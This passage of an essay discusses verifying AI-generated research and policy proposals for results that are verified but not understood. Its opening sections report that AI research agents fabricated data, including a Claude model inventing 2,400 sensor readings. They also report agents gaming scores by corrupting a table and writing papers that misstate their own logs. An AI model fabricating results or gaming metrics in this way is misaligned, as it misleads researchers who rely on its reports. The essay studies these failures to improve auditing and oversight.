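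A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, which makes the overall result look worse than the last column does. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the submissions. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers as GPT-6 Astra had. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the total of 114.

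Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. An auditor who only searched the files for each number would have accepted at least 87 per cent of these errors. To catch them, the auditor has to trace each number to the run that produced it.

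Reviewers who see only the paper miss such faults. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer-science papers. An AI reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, between its averages for papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). When they compared the papers with the agents' files, they found mismatches in 5 per cent of Codex's papers, 31 per cent of Claude Code's and 77 per cent of Kimi Code's. These agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

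Some agents raise their score without solving the problem. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program had to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. One agent's program moved values between columns, which improved the score but made the table meaningless. Meng and colleagues audited four existing research systems and one of their own, and could reproduce the reported score in 30 of 48 papers from the existing systems and in all 12 from theirs. The comparison probably favors their own system, because they designed both it and the audit and had to adapt the other systems to these tasks. It still suggests that a system makes fewer such errors if it has to link every claim to a record as it writes.

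Agents may also invent results when a task can't be done. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 assignments for which the only honest response was to admit failure. Across 231 runs with seven models, 15.6 per cent ended in outright misconduct and another 18.6 per cent in flawed work. One assignment supplied a sensor data file with column headings but no readings. A Claude model reported 2,400 rows, described the vibration and temperature of machines that didn't exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions that pressed the models to complete the task, the models made up data as often as before but disclosed it more often, and undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 to 3.2 per cent.

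These assignments were traps, so the rates don't measure how often agents fabricate in ordinary work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two projects closely and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything. Seven of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to pick out favourable results, but the agents dropped their attractive initial claims when the evidence turned out negative.

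An agent can also be honest and still reason badly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. In 68 per cent of the records analysed, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. It changed its mind after contrary evidence in only 26 per cent. The models were old, such as GPT-4o, and another AI model labelled the steps, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best agents. But the study shows why a correct answer doesn't establish that an agent's method will work next time.

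### When outsiders can't see the evidence

Researchers found these faults because they had the agents' code and logs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measured how much this access helps. An AI auditor looked for four kinds of flaw, such as letting test data leak into training. With the paper alone, its accuracy was about chance, at 46 to 58 per cent depending on the flaw, but it rose to 70 to 80 per cent when the auditor also had the logs and code.

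When a company keeps such records private, outsiders can't audit even its simple claims. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of some 96,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Any doctor could understand the claim, but the data belonged to a company called Surgisphere, which refused to give them to independent auditors. Three of the study's four authors retracted it 13 days after it appeared. By then the World Health Organization had paused and restarted its own trial of the drug.

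If experts could judge a claim once its owner published everything, the problem is access, not comprehension. The Riemann proof is the opposite case, because anyone can download it but nobody fully understands it. AlphaFold 3 began as a problem of access. DeepMind published the model's results in May 2024 without its code, then released the code to academics six months later, after many scientists had objected. Outsiders could then start testing the model without knowing any more biology than before.

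Access can also disappear after publication. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models did not fully reproduce any of those that could still be run. As Mo points out, companies change their online models without announcing it, so a later researcher may be testing a different model under the same name. Archiving the model would fix this, and disclosure rules could require companies to archive their models or give auditors confidential access. Neither remedy would help experts who had full access to a result but couldn't understand it.

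### The claims that are hardest to test

Rare harms are hard to audit even with full access to a trial's data. If a drug causes no serious reaction in *n* patients, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no serious reactions can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a trial of that size has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. At that rate, a drug taken by ten million people would harm about a thousand of them.

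Claims about slow effects are even harder to audit, because more money and computing can't shorten the wait. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers only until they gave birth could not have found the link.

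Researchers often measure an early sign instead of waiting for the long-term result, but they can choose the wrong sign. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, on the reasonable theory that the irregular beats led to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomised trial, patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo. An AI system that had learned to predict the early sign perfectly would have recommended the same drugs.

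Climate projections are hard to check because the effects are slow and the conditions fall outside the range of past records. A centre that issues a ten-day forecast twice a day can compare 730 forecasts a year with the weather, but a 30-year climate projection takes 30 years to check once. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures. Ten matched, and 14 did after correcting for how much greenhouse gas and other influences had actually changed. Those models relied on physics that people understood, which gave a reason to believe them before the results came in. A new AI climate model has no such record, and in most cases people don't have a comparable understanding of how it works.

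Nobody can repeat a one-off event, but a past event may have left evidence that a theory about it can predict. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, which implied there should be an enormous crater of the right age. In 1991 geologists identified one in Mexico.

A claim about a single future event under new conditions has no such traces to check. Suppose an AI system designed a way to cool the planet for 50 years by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and predicted that the monsoon would continue as normal. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about half a degree, so researchers could compare the design with the eruption. But that cooling lasted only a year or two, and researchers could not test the remaining 48 years in advance. Before anyone sprayed the particles, people would have to understand why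 the monsoon should continue, and understand it well enough to say what would make it fail.

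## Proposed rules for results that are verified but not understood

People already act on some findings that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it works. AI systems could make such findings far more common, and in 2026 several groups proposed rules for handling them. Their proposals include slowing the flow of new results, labeling those that nobody understands, and paying people to understand them.

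### Four rules for unexplained findings

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume for the sake of argument that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They argue that people should still direct research, because one aim of science is for people collectively to understand the world and decide what to do in it. They count a verified finding as understood only if people in the field can explain, defend and contest it, and they propose four rules for managing the gap between verified and understood findings:

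1. **Labelling.** A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
3. **Building understanding.** Funders pay people to explain verified findings, and institutions give them credit for it.
4. **Priority.** This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect which questions people pursue or what results mean for them.

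An author can label a result as understood or not in one sentence, but a yes-or-no label can mislead. For the Riemann proof, the accurate label would be "partly understood", because its main bound still lacks a readable proof. A useful label would be dated and would name the steps that lack an explanation. "Verified" also needs a standard, such as the four criteria for Lean proofs in the Xena post.

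Authors will also be tempted to claim that they understand more than they do. Heidari and Mohseni reply that other people can catch a false claim of understanding by questioning the author, whereas nobody can observe whether a researcher consulted an AI system before or after forming an opinion. Questioning works if a qualified reviewer has time to do it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that such norms don't bind a company posting its own results. Their disclosure is unusually detailed. It says that Claude drafted the section containing the four rules, working from Mohseni's outline.

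Dependence statements could become so common that readers ignore them. Suppose a tenth of all results lack an explanation and each new paper relies on ten earlier results chosen at random. About 65 per cent of new papers would then rely on at least one unexplained result. The statement would be more useful if it identified the unexplained result and what would fail without it.

Explaining results costs much more than labelling them. Heidari and Mohseni concede that paying to understand results that already work leaves less money for finding new ones. The main objection to requiring understanding is that if AI could cure a disease years sooner, more people would die if we had to understand the cure before using it. Heidari and Mohseni answer that doctors could use a treatment as soon as clinical trials showed that it worked, while other people studied why.

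They also allow researchers to skip understanding during the research itself if the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process approves it, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later study. But a democratic decision takes time that an emergency doesn't allow, and competing companies have a reason to call every project urgent.

The priority rule is the most useful of the four because it takes into account that people can't understand everything. Under this rule, medicine and engineering would probably get more money than pure mathematics, since a theorem that several kernels have checked is very unlikely to be false. The Riemann proof could still qualify because so many other results depend on the hypothesis.

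### Measuring a field's dependence on AI

Heidari and Mohseni call the gap between verified and understood findings one indicator of a field's dependence on AI, and would let each field decide how large a gap to accept. A field could track the share of its verified findings that people understand. The different kinds of rule would change the totals in the earlier five-year example, where output doubles every year from 100 results but people can still understand only 100 a year:

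| Rule | Verified after five years | Understood | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or labels only | 3,100 | 500 | 16% |
| Halve output every year | 1,550 | 450 | 29% |
| Pay for twice as much explaining | 3,100 | 900 | 29% |

With either slower output or paid explanations, people understand the same share of results, but they understand twice as many results if funders pay for explanations. If output is slowed, people understand slightly fewer results than with no rule, because in the first year they run out of results to study. A field that aimed only for a high share could therefore reach it by discovering less.

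The share also gives a trivial theorem the same weight as a cancer drug. It can also fail to measure dependence on AI, because it can include results that no AI system discovered, such as lithium's effects. Fields should separately count the results that people rely on and record which of them came from AI.

### A readable version of every proof

Yu and Jia propose a stricter requirement, which they call the Human Understandability meta-axiom. A meta-axiom, in their sense, is a rule about proofs and how people store, summarise and check them, whereas an ordinary axiom is about numbers or sets. Theirs has three parts:

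- Each verifier *a* sets a budget, β(*a*), for the time, memory or mental effort they can spend.
- Each verifier also sets a tolerance, δ(*a*), for how much of the proof's meaning a shortened version may lose.
- For every proof and every verifier, there must be a version that stays within both limits and that the verifier accepts.

A number theorist might allow 40 hours and not mind losing routine calculations, while a student might allow two hours and want only the main idea. After each software update, every verifier must still be able to get an acceptable version.

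Yu and Jia's example is a 2016 proof about colouring whole numbers red or blue. It shows that one can colour the numbers up to 7,824 without giving all three numbers in any Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The computer's record of the proof fills about 200 terabytes. A person could read a summary of the central contradiction and leave billions of small steps to a machine.

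To connect the summary to the full proof, Yu and Jia suggest replacing the omitted parts with cryptographic hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the text they stand for. A reader can use a hash to confirm that the missing part is the one a kernel checked, but not to learn what that part contains. Someone could therefore accept a shortened proof without understanding it. Yu and Jia also count kernels and specialised hardware as verifiers, and their checks don't require understanding.

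Whether the requirement can be met depends on how much loss of meaning a reader would accept. If any loss were acceptable, the sentence "a computer checked it" would be enough, but a reader who accepted none would make the requirement impossible, because for any fixed budget, some theorems have no proof short enough to fit it. Real summaries fall in between, but Yu and Jia concede that there is no agreed way to measure lost meaning. They also accept that some proofs may have no suitable version, in which case people would be able to understand only part of mathematics.

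If journals enforced the rule, they would have to reject the Riemann proof until someone explained its main bound, and mathematicians would have to wait to use a theorem that is almost certainly true. A weaker rule would be more practical. It would require authors to supply the best short version they could and list what it leaves out. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof does roughly this, with its thirteen unproved hypotheses.

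### What mathematicians' organisations ask for

Mathematicians had already proposed something similar in June. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, suggest that professional organisations could require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Its other requests include:

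- Authors should disclose the tools and computing they used, credit earlier work, and supply formal proofs where feasible.
- Human authors alone should be responsible for the correctness of their results.
- Mathematicians should continue to publish in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, and not rely on press releases or blog posts.
- Funders should support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are independent of industry.
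- Companies working with mathematicians should follow the same standards as everyone else.

Most of these rules concern labelling and checking. The requests for peer review and human descriptions would also slow publication, and the declaration says that protecting mathematicians' values may be worth a delay.

The main drawback is the time referees would need. First Proof needed 60 days of expert work to referee about 45 AI solutions. At that rate, OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts would take more than 960 days, or nearly four years of one person's working time, and many of its papers are much longer than First Proof's solutions. Peer review is also a poor way to check a formal proof. Dozens of people had compiled the Riemann proof before a journal could have found a referee. Referees would be more useful judging whether the human description explains anything.

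Authors can take responsibility for a result's correctness without understanding it, because they can rely on a kernel. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) say that people must also remain responsible for understanding a result and judging its value. If journals applied this to each author, Alpöge could not yet publish the Riemann proof, but if they applied it to mathematicians in general, nobody in particular would have to understand the result or judge its value.

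Companies don't have to follow any of these standards. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but the mathematicians instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, whose nine members are unpaid. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results. The group can publish its advice, but it can't make a company follow it.

The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, published a report in October. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes the Academy's summary, which lists these priorities: education and skills, independent verification, access to AI, research assessment, publication and shared infrastructure. The Academy expects people to remain essential for finding good questions, supplying key ideas, judging whether AI results are reliable and developing understanding.

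These priorities mostly increase what people can do, so they wouldn't delay any discoveries, but they need funding and compete with each other. A centre for independent verification could certify thousands of theorems without explaining one, and it would have much better figures to show its funders than a group that spent a year explaining a single proof. Achieving the Academy's aims will therefore depend on whether research assessment credits explanations as well as checks.

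### Academic credit for explanations

Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, proposes a specific way to give that credit. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he wants universities to treat a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have treated the solution of an open problem. Such an explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?" It can be as technical as the subject requires, so he isn't asking universities to reward popular videos.

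A proof usually starts with definitions, and every statement in it has to be correct. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after showing what problem it solves, and it may start with an idea that turns out to be wrong. For example, you might first define a prime as a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself, which makes 1 a prime. But you also want every number to break down into primes in only one way, and if 1 is a prime, 6 is 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. So you change the definition to exclude 1. A textbook that only states that a prime is greater than 1 is correct but doesn't show why anyone would choose that rule.

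Sanderson suggests judging an explanation by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. He admits that the answer isn't as definite as a proof check and that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." Committees would have to read the work and argue about it, and could favour a pleasant style over a deep explanation.

The present system also discourages mathematicians from explaining their subject. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for roughly five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the subject by leading experts. He has said that winning a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, made him feel freer to take on such work. If only Fields Medalists feel free to do it, far too few explanations will be written.

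The more serious objection is that AI systems may learn to write excellent motivated explanations. Readers would benefit, but a committee could no more infer from an explanation than from a proof that the named author understood the mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, suggest a way round this, which is to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when hiring. Heidari and Mohseni likewise want doctoral students to defend their methods aloud and criticise unfamiliar work.

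Live tests take a lot of staff time. If three examiners spent an hour with each of 200 applicants, that would take 600 hours of staff time, so a department could examine only a shortlist. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends new incentives and forms of publication for exposition, and acknowledges that many of its changes may temporarily increase the burden on staff. The 32 mathematicians at the summit thought departments could adopt some of the hiring recommendations immediately.

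Credit for explanations is still the best of these proposals for narrowing the gap, because it rewards the missing work. A university could also judge an explanation by testing how well its readers understood the result.

### Two papers a month

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has tried to slow output. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two papers per calendar month and have only three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools for screening papers. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, but only two more years to reach 40,363. Gault (2026) quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who says that a relatively small proportion of authors take up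 a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives a record total of 42,152 for October, 4.4 per cent more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. If submissions double every two years, they grow by about 3 per cent in an average month, so the limit may have slowed growth a little, but one month isn't enough to tell.

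The limit is also easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Five co-authors taking turns could post ten papers a month.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the burden falls on honest researchers, such as a student posting thesis chapters or a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work. Rejected papers also count toward the limit of two. Avasthi would prefer automatic checks, with faster treatment for authors who provide their data, code and a record of what AI did. Some evidence supports this idea, since access to code and logs greatly improved an AI auditor's accuracy.

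A limit on submissions can protect moderators and referees, and Heidari and Mohseni think that preserving human peer review will require one. It does much less for understanding, because arXiv's moderators check whether a paper meets basic standards, and giving them more time doesn't produce explanations. The limit also doesn't apply to a company that publishes on its own website. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a day, which one person would need 30 years to submit to arXiv at two a month.

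### The human oversight duty in EU law

Governments can bind companies, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains a duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
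- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, and stop the system.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or helping to run the electricity supply. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules were to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

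Article 14 doesn't cover scientific claims as such. The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, along with their output. A general-purpose model such as Claude doesn't qualify, because people also use it for other things. But proving theorems isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the oversight duty wouldn't apply to the Riemann proof either.

The duty can apply once someone turns a finding into a high-risk system. In Sahai's example of an AI-designed fusion plant, Article 14 could cover an AI system that controlled the plant's safety equipment, but not the one that designed the plant. An operator would need to be able to stop the controller, but Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to understand why the plant was safe. Nuclear regulators would have to require that under other laws.

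Where the duty does apply, complying costs money for design, training and staff, and can slow decisions. The Act also presumes that a suitable overseer exists. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no test of competence. Lin and colleagues' minimum level of understanding could serve as one.

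The main objection to Article 14 is that the power to override a system helps only if the overseer knows when to use it. The people judging hotel reviews had that power and still did worse than the AI alone. For some systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two people can each compare a face with a photograph, but a second reviewer adds little if neither can follow an AI system's reasoning.

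An organisation might also find that nobody passes a serious test of competence. On a strict reading of "effectively", it then couldn't lawfully use the system for a high-risk purpose, however accurate the system was. On a looser reading, it could send someone on a training course and let them approve decisions they don't understand.
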